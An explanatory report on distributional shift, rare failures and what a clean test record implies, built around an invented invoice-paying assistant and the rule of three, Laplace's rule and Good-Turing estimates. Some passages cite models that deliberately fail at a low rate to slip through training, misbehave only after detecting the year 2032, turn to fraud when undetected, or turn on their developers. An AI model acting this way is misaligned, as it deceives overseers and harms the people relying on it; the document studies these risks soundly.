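# Distributional shift and rare events: what a clean training record says about later failures

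## Why a failure can be absent from training and appear in use

In machine learning, distributional shift is a difference between the situations in which developers train and test a system and those it encounters in use. It is the usual explanation when a system with a clean test record begins to fail after release. But a system can also begin to fail when the situations it encounters are the same as in testing, because a failure too rare to show up in the test can still occur after enough use. The distinction matters most where even one failure is unacceptable, which is why much of the work on it comes from AI safety researchers.

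In an invented case, an AI assistant pays a company's invoices well, except that it pays the wrong amount whenever an invoice is in Icelandic krónur. One invoice in a million is in krónur, so the assistant's probability of failure is one in a million per run, where a run is one use of the system on one input. The developers test it on 100,000 invoices and see no failure. The company then uses it 10 million times.

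### Three causes of a first failure

Suppose the mix of invoices is the same in use as in the test. The developers then had a 90.5% chance of a clean test despite the flaw. In use, the company should expect about 10 wrong payments, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. Only the exposure, the number of runs in which a failure could occur, has increased.

A factor of 100 between test and use is modest for commercial language models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study from a team based mostly at the AI developer Anthropic, reports that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while the models answer billions a day. A footnote in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* applies the same arithmetic to a system that behaves badly on purpose. Even if such a system could not tell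 training from use, it could act harmfully with a constant probability, low enough to get through training and high enough to cause a catastrophe eventually, because systems usually spend far more time in use than in training.

Suppose the company now opens an office in Reykjavik, and krónur invoices become 1,000 times as common, rising from one in a million to one in a thousand. After 100,000 runs, no more than the developers ran in the test, the company has about 100 wrong payments. The assistant and the list of currencies it handles are the same, and only the frequencies have changed. This is reweighting, a shift that changes the probabilities of events that were already possible and adds no new ones.

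Reweighting is the main reason some researchers care about probabilities that look too small to matter. Wu and Hilton (2024) motivate *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* by noting that a shift can make a model's worst behaviour much more likely. In a later talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) put the region of interest at less than one in a billion for a tester who can run a billion passes through the model. If the probability of failure were exactly one in a billion per run, the company's 10 million runs would have about a 1% chance of producing a failure. A thousandfold reweighting would bring the expected number of failures back up to 10.

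The remaining cause is support change, in which an event that had probability zero becomes possible. Suppose that the assistant handles krónur correctly, but a country introduces a new currency after training has ended, and the assistant misreads it. No invoice in that currency existed during training or testing, so even 100 billion test runs would not have revealed the failure. If one invoice in a thousand now uses the new currency, 100,000 runs in use will again produce about 100 wrong payments. Hilton gives a more sinister example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

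| Cause | Failure probability in testing | Failure probability in use | Chance of a clean test (100,000 runs) | Runs in use | Expected failures in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90.5% | 10,000,000 | 10 |
| Reweighting | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 90.5% | 100,000 | 100 |
| Support change | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 100,000 | 100 |

Reweighting and support change look alike to the company, since each produces about 100 wrong payments in 100,000 runs. A longer test could have exposed the reweighting failure, because three million runs would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one krónur invoice, but no number of runs would have included an invoice in a currency that did not yet exist.

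The krónur error is a conditional failure, which occurs whenever a particular trigger is present and not otherwise. If the failure were instead random, with the assistant having a one-in-a-million chance of misreading any invoice, the exposure figures would be exactly the same. But the Reykjavik office would not have changed the failure rate, because krónur invoices would be no more likely to be misread than others. A shift in the inputs raises the failure rate only if the failure is more likely on the inputs that have become more common.

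### Distribution, sample and support

A probability distribution shows the possible values of something and how often each might occur, according to a textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety. The training distribution, written P, is the process that generates the invoices used to train and test the assistant. It can be pictured as an endless supply of invoices in which one in a million is in krónur. The deployment distribution, written Q, is the process that generates the invoices the assistant receives in use. This report uses "distributional shift" to mean any difference between P and Q. Others define the term differently; CeSIA, for instance, defines it as a change in the data over time.

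Developers see only a sample of P, a finite set of inputs drawn from it, here 100,000 invoices. The support of P is the set of events to which P gives a non-zero probability. Krónur invoices are in the support, but they are so rare that the sample most likely contains none. Invoices in the new currency are outside the support, so the sample cannot contain any. When both are missing, a developer cannot tell from the sample alone which of them P includes.

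A kind of input that was missing from earlier data can appear in use even when the distribution has not shifted. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes two experiments where this can happen. In one, a language model holds a one-token password that it must not reveal. Most prompts are harmless, but an optimisation procedure has tuned a small share of them to extract the password. In the other, a program navigates a grid with hazardous cells, and a small share of the grids are dense with hazards. Schwarzer and Niekum chose these shares so that a small evaluation set would usually contain no dangerous cases, while the much larger set standing in for deployment would contain about three on average. Both sets come from the same distribution.

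The 90.5% figure also assumes that the runs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that every run is a separate draw from the same distribution, so one krónur invoice makes the next neither more nor less likely. Real invoices may not arrive this way. If krónur invoices still make up one in a million overall but always arrive in batches of 50, because one Icelandic supplier bills once a year, the chance of a clean test rises from 90.5% to about 99.8%. In 10 million runs the company should still expect 10 wrong payments on average, but it has roughly an 82% chance of seeing none, and any wrong payments come in batches of 50.

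*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* makes the same assumption when it forecasts failures in use.

The 2026 paper multiplies the number of queries by the measured failure probability as a first-order approximation, which leaves out correlated, adaptive and adversarial behaviour. Leaving out correlation alone is stricter than necessary. As the batches show, the expected number of failures stays at 10 when runs are no longer independent, though the chance of seeing none changes. Adaptive users are a harder problem, because people who look for weaknesses like the krónur one change the failure probability itself. Systems that act in a sequence of steps also change it, because each action affects which inputs come next.

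### Why low average loss leaves rare failures alone

Training can fail to remove the krónur error before any test. It lowers the average loss over the inputs in the training sample, where the loss is a number that measures how bad an output is. Suppose a wrong payment has a loss of 1 and a correct payment has a loss of 0. Suppose also that the assistant attaches a clumsy covering note in one run out of 100, with a loss of 0.1 each time.

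Over all of P, the clumsy notes contribute 0.001 to the average loss. The krónur error contributes 0.000001, a thousandth as much. Training that removes one clumsy note in a thousand therefore lowers the average loss as much as training that fixes the krónur error completely. If fixing the error makes the assistant even slightly less accurate on common invoices, the average loss rises.

Developers can raise the loss for a wrong payment, but whether this corrects the krónur error depends largely on which invoices the training sample happens to include. A loss of 1,000 instead of 1 would make the error count as much as all the clumsy notes together in the average over P, but developers can only compute the average over their sample. If the training sample also holds 100,000 invoices, there is again a 90.5% chance that none of them is in krónur, and training then gets no direct signal about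 the error, however large the loss. In the other 9.5% of cases, the sample usually holds a single krónur invoice, which counts for ten times its true share, and training may well correct the error.

Training can still remove rare errors. An assistant that has learned to read amounts in fifty other currencies may also read krónur correctly, even if it has never seen them. That would be a side effect of learning the common cases. The low average loss is no evidence that this has happened, because the krónur error changes the average by only one part in a million of the loss scale.

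The Alignment Research Center points out that training for average performance can fail to control the probability of harmful tail events, the rare events at the far end of a distribution. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a proposal to write acceptable behaviour directly into the loss, and finds the resulting guarantee fairly weak, because it covers only the average case and no longer holds once P and Q differ. In the running example, the average loss in use doubles when the Reykjavik office opens, even though the assistant has not changed, because the krónur error, still at a loss of 1, now contributes 0.001 to the average, as much as the clumsy notes.

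### From a first failure to a response

When the company discovers the first wrong payment, it has to work out which cause produced it, because the remaining risk and the right repair both depend on the cause. Under pure exposure, the failure rate has not changed, and a longer test or a slower release would have helped. Under reweighting, the developers need test invoices that resemble the ones now arriving. A beta test, a trial with a limited group of real users, can supply some of these, though Jones and colleagues note that it does not deal with changes over time. Under support change, more draws from P do not help. The developers have to construct the new kind of input themselves or find a way to learn how the system would handle it without having examples.

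*Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a classification of AI incidents, distinguishes two of these problems: test queries that do not match production queries, and failures that become visible only at scale. Both belong to a wider class of evaluation failures that makes up 10% of the paper's labelled incidents. The true share is probably higher, because gaps in testing do not trigger alerts and users can rarely trace a complaint back to them.

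The acceptable level of risk depends on how much harm a failure does. Ten wrong payments in 10 million are a nuisance, but the company can reverse them and add the invoices to the training data. If the failure is giving someone working instructions for making a chemical weapon, the relevant figure is the probability that it happens at least once. Christiano (2016), in *learning with catastrophes*, defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, and argues that traditional machine learning typically has no reliable way to avoid such events without strong statistical assumptions. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The Alignment Research Center uses nearly the same definition but classifies a car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable, not catastrophic. Whether a probability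 of one in a million is acceptable depends on this classification, which the mathematics of rare failures cannot determine.

The causes can also act together. If the company makes all 10 million runs after the Reykjavik office opens, it should expect about 10,000 wrong payments, about 10 of which would have happened without the office.

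## Choosing a definition of distributional shift

Whether the wrong krónur payments result from a distributional shift depends on what the term means, and at least four definitions are in use.

The widest definition covers any difference between P and Q. In Marco Taboga's online textbook Statlect (2021), for example, a shift occurs when the data used to build and test a model come from one probability distribution and the production data come from another. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a dataset-checking tool, likewise describes a gap between the training and operational distributions.

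A narrower definition covers only changes in support. People seldom state it, but they assume it when they argue that enough training data would contain every possible situation and so rule out shift.

An input could also be defined as a shift if it is absent from the sample the developers drew, regardless of its probability under P.

The remaining definition covers what Daniel Dewey, in *My understanding of the alignment problem*, calls "high-level" shifts, which change the broader circumstances but leave the basic workings of a domain alone. One of his examples is a model that keeps maximising a company's profit and growth during a national emergency. Cause and effect work as they did in training, so the model is as capable as before, but its goal no longer suits the circumstances.

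Applied to the three variants of the invoice example, the definitions give these verdicts:

| Definition of shift | Same mix of invoices, more runs (exposure) | Reykjavik office opens (reweighting) | New currency appears (support change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference between P and Q | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change of support only | No | No | Yes |
| Input absent from the sample | Yes, if the sample held no krónur invoice | Yes, if the sample held no krónur invoice | Yes |
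| Change in the kind of situation | No | Unclear | Unclear |

Some entries are "unclear" because the definition doesn't specify how general a feature has to be before a change in it counts as a shift. A foreign office, for example, is a large change for the company but a small one for an assistant that reads amounts off invoices.

### Which part of the distribution changed

Machine learning researchers usually start from the widest definition and then sort shifts by what has changed. Write x for an input, here an invoice, and y for the correct output, here the right payment. P gives a probability to every pair of the two, and that joint probability splits in two ways:

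P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

The expression P(y | x) is the probability of y given x. Three kinds of shift follow from asking which factor changed and which stayed put:

- Covariate shift: P(x) ≠ Q(x), while P(y | x) = Q(y | x). Some inputs become more or less common, and the correct output for each input stays the same.
- Label shift, also called prior-probability shift: P(y) ≠ Q(y), while P(x | y) = Q(x | y). Some outputs become more or less common, and the inputs that go with each output look as they did before.
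- Concept shift: P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x). The correct output for the same input changes. Many authors add the condition that P(x) = Q(x).

Shimodaira (2000) is the usual reference for covariate shift. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues (2009) edited the standard collection, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, in which "dataset shift" means any change in the joint distribution. SOCR, a statistics teaching site at the University of Michigan, now lists the three-way classification among its learning goals. Terminology still varies, and some authors use "concept shift" for every kind of distributional shift.

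The Reykjavik office causes a covariate shift because krónur invoices become more common but the right payment for any particular invoice stays the same. A label shift would occur if the assistant also sorted invoices into genuine and fraudulent ones, and fraud became twice as common while fraudulent invoices looked the same as before.

Concept shift requires an input with more than one possible answer. Some invoices print only "kr", an abbreviation that Danish, Norwegian, Swedish and Icelandic suppliers all use. Before the office opened, "kr 5,000" on a page with no other clue to the currency almost always meant Danish kroner. Now it often means Icelandic krónur, which are worth roughly a twentieth as much. The same page can now require a different payment because the distribution of suppliers' countries has changed and the page does not record the country. Changes in user behaviour or measurement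 error can have the same effect.

The right repair depends on the type of shift. Under covariate shift, the old examples are still labelled correctly, and Shimodaira's method reuses them by giving more weight to those that will be more common in use. Under concept shift, training on the old "kr" invoices leads the assistant to choose the wrong currency, so the company may have to collect and label new invoices, or give the assistant another input that identifies the currency, such as the supplier's address.

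The taxonomy does not, however, separate reweighting from support change, so a developer who knows only that a shift is covariate does not yet know whether the old data are of any use. The new currency nominally counts as covariate shift, because new invoices appear and the right payment for an old one has not changed. But P(y | x) is undefined for an input that has probability zero under P, so the condition that it stays the same is meaningless there. Reweighting the old examples does not help either, since none of them are in the new currency.

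### When every new input counts as a shift

Taken literally, the sample-based definition counts every invoice the company receives as a shift, because each has its own number and date. If all 10 million runs in use are shifts and 10 of them fail, knowing that a run is a shift doesn't help predict whether it will fail.

A looser definition counts an input as new only if it lies outside the range of the sample. One precise way to define that range is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the sample points. If we describe each invoice by two numbers, such as its amount and its number of line items, we can plot the sample on paper, and the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. With more features, the hull has more dimensions but the same definition. Prediction inside the hull is interpolation and prediction outside it is extrapolation, which many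 people expect to be less reliable.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that with realistic amounts of data, new inputs of more than about 100 dimensions almost never fall inside the hull. The argument starts from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 about points drawn at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies inside the hull of N earlier ones goes to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. At 100 dimensions that threshold is about 11 trillion points. A sample of 100,000, as in the invoice test, exceeds the threshold only up to about 44 dimensions. These figures are rough because the theorem describes a limit.

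In simulations, Balestriero and colleagues found that the number of data points needed to surround a new one grows exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds all the data. Real data do not fill a ball evenly and may occupy a simpler shape inside the high-dimensional space, but this helps less than it seems to. The growth is exponential even for data along a single curve, if the curve winds through many dimensions.

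They then took the 512 numbers that a trained network computes for each image in ImageNet, using a million training images and 100,000 test images, and kept a random few of those numbers. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share was 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. For CIFAR, a dataset of smaller images, the corresponding shares were 92%, 21% and zero.

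This can happen without any shift. If we draw random points on the rim of a circle and join them into a polygon, every new point drawn the same way falls outside the polygon. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes the general point that high-dimensional volume concentrates near the boundary, so generalising from complex data requires extrapolation even when the data are i.i.d.

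Researchers dispute whether this describes what neural networks do. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs them, to find the underlying space of activity in a classifier's last hidden layer. That space had few dimensions, and better classifiers had fewer. Most test inputs lay inside the hull there. So whether an input lies inside the hull depends on the space one chooses, which is already awkward for a definition.

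Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull does not indicate how well a model generalises, since the inputs to models that perform very well are nearly always outside it. Bonnasse-Gahot finds most inputs inside the hull, but also doubts that membership is the relevant criterion. Defining shift as falling outside the hull would count most ordinary generalisation as shift.

If we amend the sample-based definition to sort inputs into broad kinds, such as currencies, and count an input as a shift only if its kind was missing from the sample, then whether a shift has occurred can depend on luck in sampling. Two companies could each draw 100,000 invoices from the same P and end up with identical assistants, including the krónur error, even though only the first company's sample contains a krónur invoice. If both later receive the same krónur invoice and pay it wrongly, only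 the second has suffered a distributional shift under this definition, although P, Q, the assistant and the error are the same for both.

It is still useful to know which inputs are absent from the sample, because the developers have no direct evidence about them. But absence is a property of a single input, while a shift is a relation between two distributions. DataEval's software handles the two separately. Its drift detection tests whether a whole batch of incoming data is statistically consistent with the training data, while its out-of-distribution detection works on single inputs. In the exposure variant, a good out-of-distribution detector might well flag the first krónur invoice, and a drift detector would be correct not to.

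### When only new possibilities count

If the sample is too unstable a reference point, an alternative is to imagine unlimited training data drawn from P. Every input that could occur under P would then have appeared in training, and only an event outside the support of P could be new to the system. A long forum discussion about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, tested a similar idea.

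Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and what the developers want. An inner alignment failure occurs, roughly, when a system ends up pursuing something other than that objective. John Wentworth (2020) argued in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* that whenever a system does well in training but badly in deployment, and training found the best-scoring system, the fault lies in outer alignment, because the training environment was a poor stand-in for the deployment environment.

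His illustration treats evolution as a training process that selects for reproduction. The arrival of contraceptive pills is a support change, because the ancestral environment had none. A taste for them did not lower reproduction then, but it does now. Masturbation was already possible in that environment, and evolution never removed it, much as training can leave the krónur error in place when it is already possible under P.

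Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who introduced the inner and outer terminology, objected in the comments that he had defined outer alignment for the objective alone. Under his definition, an objective is aligned if every model that is optimal for it, given perfect optimisation and unlimited data (all the training and deployment data), behaves as intended. Another participant, who had discussed it with him, said this means every possible input appears during training, which is impossible in practice but lets one set generalisation aside in theory.

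The reply, apparently from Wentworth, was that this leaves open how often each input appears. The best strategy for a data set that is 25% training data would differ from the best strategy for one that is 98% training data. The share from deployment can even shrink toward zero while the amount of data from both environments grows without limit. Suppose that among N invoices the number from Reykjavik is the square root of N. As N grows from a million to a trillion, the number of Reykjavik invoices rises from 1,000 to a million, but their share falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. In the limit, the best strategy for this data set is the best strategy for the data without Reykjavik. Another comment in the thread describes the same danger for a system that misbehaves on particular inputs. If those inputs are rare in training and common in deployment, the system earns a high reward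 first and behaves badly later.

Hubinger could answer this, at least for supervised learning, where each training input comes with a correct output, by pointing out that a perfect score requires the right answer on every input, however rare. This is a good answer for the krónur error, because a legible krónur invoice has exactly one right payment. An assistant that truly minimised its average loss over P would read krónur correctly whether such invoices were one in a thousand or one in a million.

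The defence fails when the same input can have different correct outputs. The example in the thread is a system that learns to detect cancer from MRI scans. In a finite data set no two scans are identical, so the system can be right about every one. With unlimited data, identical scans would recur, some from patients with cancer and some from patients without, because a scan does not contain enough information to determine whether a patient has cancer. The system would then have to give whichever diagnosis is more common for that scan.

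A change in frequency alone can reverse the best answer. Suppose a certain ambiguous scan turns up in 6% of patients with cancer and 1% of patients without. At the hospital that supplies the training data, 10% of scanned patients have cancer. Among 1,000 patients there, 6 of the 100 with cancer and 9 of the 900 without produce this scan. The chance of cancer given the scan is therefore 6 in 15, or 40%, so the best single answer is "no cancer".

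A second hospital sees sicker patients, and 20% of them have cancer. Among 1,000 patients there, 12 with cancer and 8 without produce the scan, so a patient with this scan has a 60% chance of cancer and the best answer is "cancer". A system that learned to answer "no cancer" at the first hospital will be wrong about this scan 60% of the time at the second, while answering "cancer" would be wrong 40% of the time. More data from the first hospital would only confirm that the chance of cancer given this scan is 40% there. The scan could occur with or without cancer at both hospitals, so the support has not changed. The taxonomy calls this label shift, and the example shows that label shift usually changes P(y | x) too.

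The argument does not require exact repetition. As the thread notes, real learning systems cannot represent every possible function, and they treat many different inputs as the same. When two scans look alike to the system, it has to compromise between them, and the compromise depends on how common each one is. This happens with the "kr" invoices. It also happens when an assistant has too little capacity to learn a separate rule for krónur, because it will do best on average by getting the common currencies right.

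Hubinger accepted a definition of outer alignment that excludes generalisation, since he wanted the term to be about something else. That is reasonable for outer alignment, but excluding generalisation would not work for a definition of shift, because the Reykjavik office would then not count as a shift even though it multiplies the failure rate by a thousand.

Support also depends on how one describes the situation. Statlect describes a shift as data collection under only some of the possible values of a background variable, such as one period of economic policy or one segment of a population. The developers may not observe this variable. Under this description, the Reykjavik case does involve a support change, because the company never had an office in Iceland while the developers were collecting data, even though invoices in krónur were already possible. The same event can therefore be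 a reweighting of the invoices and a support change in the company's circumstances.

### Whether every catastrophe is a shift

Dewey focuses on the circumstances. He describes two ways that training can produce a harmful model. In what he calls evaluation breakdown, the model already behaves badly in training, but the person or program that scores it cannot tell. In a high-level shift, the model actually behaves well in training, then behaves badly when the broader situation changes. One of his examples is a model that turns to fraud once it becomes possible to get away with it.

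A commenter on the post, whom Dewey addresses as Richard and who is almost certainly the AI researcher Richard Ngo, doubted that high-level shift captures the real worry. Ngo argued that a model could stay in the same environment and grow more intelligent during training until it realises that it could turn on its developers. Humans, too, acquired the skills and goals that make them dangerous to other species while still in their ancestral environment. They then changed their surroundings themselves, so the shift was a consequence of the underlying problem. He added that everything in the real world shifts all the time, so the concept rules out little.

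Dewey thought both cases fitted the definition. If a more capable model finds new ways to do harm in some set of situations, either its trainers cannot recognise the behaviour as harmful, or those situations arise in practice but not in training. The good behaviour of an earlier version is no evidence about the current one. Humans do their damage in an environment that plainly differs from the one that shaped them. Someone overseeing that process could have tried to certify beforehand that humans would be harmless under any circumstances, or kept them in a sandbox where the situations stayed the same.

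Ngo answered that if shift means situations not visited in training, then any catastrophic misbehaviour is a shift by definition, since the agent caused no catastrophes in training. He did not deny that shifts happen on the way to catastrophes, but he did not think they were an interesting description of what is going on. In an analogy he called unfair, he compared this to saying that the main problem in making humans safe is that some now live in different places from their ancestors. It would be true that most dangerous behaviour happens away from where those ancestors lived, but this would explain very little.

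The objection is strong against a definition based on the situations the developers happened to visit. It does not apply to a definition based on a difference between P and Q, because in the exposure variant the first failure occurs without any shift. A random failure is a counterexample even on the narrower reading, because the assistant can misread an ordinary invoice of a kind it has handled correctly thousands of times. Neither half of Dewey's account covers that case either, since the bad behaviour never occurred in training but the situation was familiar. This does not contradict Dewey, who claims only that the two halves cover a pretty large part of the possible failures, but the omission is large for a system with billions of runs.

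Ngo's complaint about explanation still holds. An assistant that could read krónur would have no failures when the Reykjavik office opened. A shift explains why failures became frequent at a particular time, but it doesn't explain the flaw that was there all along. His human example adds a further complication, because a system that acts on its surroundings partly determines Q. Two systems released into the same world can therefore end up with different deployment distributions. Calling the result a shift is correct but tells the developers little about what they should have changed.

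Dewey's framing is still useful in practice because it directs attention to things developers can do, such as keeping the situations where the system is used close to those in training, or looking for situations they have missed. If the problem lies in how the system reasons, as Ngo suspects, those measures may only postpone the failure.

### Specifying P

The working definition counts any difference between P and Q as distributional shift. It distinguishes the Reykjavik office from mere exposure, and it does not depend on which invoices happened to be in the sample. But nobody observes P, so the developers must decide which process their finite set of invoices represents, and more than one answer is defensible.

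They might take P to be the company's own archive, where their dataset came from. They might take it to be the test suite, which could contain invoices that somebody wrote for testing. Or they might take it to be all the invoices that businesses anywhere were sending at the time of training. Suppose that one invoice in 20,000 worldwide is in krónur, and that a careful tester had made one in 1,000 of the suite's invoices krónur invoices.

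| Choice of P | Krónur invoices under P | Change when the office opens (Q = 1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Company archive | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times as common |
| All invoices worldwide | 1 in 20,000 | 20 times as common |
| Test suite with added krónur invoices | 1 in 1,000 | None |

With the last of these choices, a test of 100,000 runs would have included about 100 krónur invoices, and the developers would almost certainly have found the error. The choice can also change the type of shift. If the new currency was already circulating abroad when training ended, its arrival at the company is a support change relative to the archive but a reweighting relative to the world. It could therefore have come up in testing only if the test cases were drawn from the world rather than the archive.

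An exercise in Statlect shows how much this can matter with real data. Taboga fits a regression model to 270 observations of inflation five times, each time training on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest. When he shuffles the observations first, the model explains between 52% and 67% of the variation in every test portion. When he keeps them in time order, so that each test portion covers a period missing from the training data, the model explains 55% to 68% in four periods and does worse than a flat average in the earliest one. He suspects a structural break near the start of the series.

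Shuffling treats the whole series as one distribution, while keeping the order allows each period to have its own. The data do not determine which is right. Whether the model appears to do worse in some periods also depends on the metric. In the earliest block, it scores low on explained variation because inflation varied little then, but its squared error of 0.076 is within the range of the shuffled tests. The largest squared error, 0.142, is in the fourth block, where the model still explains 55% of the variation.

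The developers also have to decide which features of an input to include in its description. A comment under Wentworth's post gives an extreme case, in which somebody attaches a 0 to every training input and a 1 to every deployment input. P and Q then have no inputs in common, even if nothing else differs. An invoice's date is much like this tag, because every invoice in use is dated later than every invoice in training. If the description included the date, the exposure variant would also be a shift, with a complete change of support. This makes precise Ngo's remark that everything shifts all the time.

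In the invoice example, P is the process that generated the company's invoices up to release, described by currency but not by date. Leaving out the date is harmless as long as the assistant reads amounts the same way every year. For Hilton's deceptive model, whose behavior changes in 2032, the description has to include the date.

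## What a test record with no failures shows

The developers in the invoice example do not know that their assistant fails once in a million runs. They have only a sample of 100,000 invoices from P, all of which the assistant paid correctly. Many flawed assistants would produce the same record as a flawless one, so the record can only put a likely upper limit on the probability of failure.

### The rule of three

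Let p be the probability that a run fails and n the number of test runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)^n, which gets smaller as p gets larger. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would have given a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they keep is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is very close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For example, if none of 1,500 patients in a drug trial has a bad reaction, the upper bound on the rate of bad reactions is about 1 in 500.

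For 100,000 clean runs the bound is 3 in 100,000, and at that rate the company would have 300 wrong payments in its 10 million runs. The true expected number is 10, but the test record alone does not rule out 300. Bringing the bound down to one in a million would take 3 million clean runs, and at the true failure rate a test that long has only a 5% chance of staying clean. To be confident of no more than one expected failure in use, the developers would need 30 million clean runs, three times as many as the company plans to make.

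The 95% confidence level means that if p were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would have no failures. The probability that p is below the bound may differ from 95%, because it also depends on how likely the different values of p were before the test.

### Laplace's rule and the choice of prior

Bayesian statistics makes this dependence explicit. The developers start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and update it on the test results. The oldest such answer is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century to work out the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. After s failures in n runs, it puts the probability that the next run fails at

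(s + 1)/(n + 2)

After 100,000 runs with no failures, Laplace's prior gives an expected failure probability of 1 in 100,002, or about 100 failures in 10 million runs. It also gives a 95% probability that the true failure probability is below about 3 in 100,000, which matches the bound from the rule of three.

They agree only because Laplace's prior is uniform, which means that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the test. This is a strange thing to believe about a finished product. It gives the assistant a 50% chance of failing on more than half of all invoices, and only a one-in-a-million chance of failing less than once in a million runs. A developer might prefer to spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude (a log-uniform prior), so that p is as likely to lie between one in a billion and one in 100 million as between 1% and 10%. Another might think there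 is a 50% chance that the assistant has no flaw at all. The same clean record then leads to very different forecasts:

| Prior | Estimated failure probability after 100,000 clean runs | Expected failures in 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 (Laplace) | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| Log-uniform from one in a billion to 1 | 1 in 860,000 | 12 |
| 50% no flaw, 50% log-uniform | 1 in 3 million | 3.4 |
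| 50% no flaw, 50% uniform | 1 in 10 billion | 0.001 |

The last forecast is so low because, under the uniform prior, any flaw would almost certainly cause a failure within 100,000 runs, so a clean test makes it almost certain that there is no flaw. Under the log-uniform prior, a flaw can cause failures very rarely, and the same test only lowers the probability of a flaw from 50% to 29%.

A longer test would shrink all these numbers, but a test of n runs does little to distinguish between probabilities far below 1/n. The developers had a 90.5% chance of a clean record if p is one in a million, and a 99.9% chance if p is one in 100 million. The clean record therefore favours the lower value by a factor of only 1.1, so a developer who thought the higher value ten times as likely before the test should still think it about nine times as likely afterwards.

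### Missing mass

So far every run has counted the same, but the developers also know which kinds of invoice the sample contained and how often each came up. From this they can estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability, under P, of everything that did not appear in the sample. *Innovation* (2026), a paper on false statements by language models, writes the missing mass as p(U), where U is the set of statements missing from the training data.

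I. J. Good published a simple estimate of this quantity in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, so it is now known as the Good-Turing estimate:

missing mass ≈ (number of types seen exactly once)/n

Suppose the developers sort the invoices by supplier and find 2,000 suppliers with exactly one invoice each. The estimate is that 2,000/100,000, or about 2%, of new invoices will come from suppliers not in the sample. In 10 million runs, that is about 200,000 invoices.

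This works because an invoice picked at random from the sample can stand in for the next one to arrive, since both come from P. Its supplier is missing from the other 99,999 invoices only if that supplier appears exactly once in the sample, which is true of 2% of the invoices. If supplier k has probability p_k, the expected value of the estimate is the sum of p_k(1 − p_k)^(n−1) over all suppliers, and the expected missing mass is the sum of p_k(1 − p_k)^n. Corresponding terms differ only by a factor of (1 − p_k), which is close to 1 for any rare supplier.

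The assistant may still handle nearly all unseen suppliers well, and the developers have some evidence that it does. If unseen suppliers account for 2% of runs and the overall failure probability is at most 3 in 100,000, then the assistant fails on at most about 1 in 670 runs with unseen suppliers. The assistant also passed on all 2,000 invoices from suppliers seen only once, each of which tested it on a rare supplier. Applying the rule of three to those invoices gives the same limit, 3/2,000 or 0.15%.

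The estimate also depends on how the developers group the invoices. The same sample could give any of these results:

| How the developers define a type | Types seen exactly once | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | 0 | 0 |
| Currency and supplier's country | 30 | 0.03% |
| Supplier | 2,000 | 2% |
| Exact invoice, with its number and date | 100,000 | 100% |

Each of these estimates the probability of a different kind of novelty, so none of them is wrong. The most useful grouping puts invoices in the same type only if the assistant treats them alike, so that one correct payment shows that the rest of the type is safe. For the krónur error, that grouping is by currency. But to choose it, the developers would already have to know that the assistant's mistakes depend on currency, and they could have grouped invoices by many other features.

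The estimate is also coarse. When invoices are grouped by currency, it is zero, although krónur invoices have a probability of one in a million and are missing from the sample. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) cites classical results that the error of the estimate is, with high probability, of the order of 1/√n, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For 100,000 runs, that is about 0.3 percentage points. This error is small compared with the 2% of invoices that come from new suppliers, but thousands of times larger than the probability of a krónur invoice.

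### When an unseen case is almost certain to fail

For some tasks, missing mass translates almost directly into a failure rate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it to explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence, with birthdays as the example. Nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so a model that has never seen it can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible answers are wrong. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text and models seldom get it wrong, but an obscure person's may appear only once, in an obituary.

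By Good and Turing's reasoning, the share of birthdays that appear exactly once indicates how many do not appear at all. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model, meaning a model that has only learned to imitate its training text, to be wrong on at least 20% of birthday facts. The precise theorem is a little weaker. With at least 99% probability,

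error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the number of questions that appear exactly once with a real answer, divided by the number of training examples N. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. δ measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model's outputs and the training examples fall among the answers the model considers likely.

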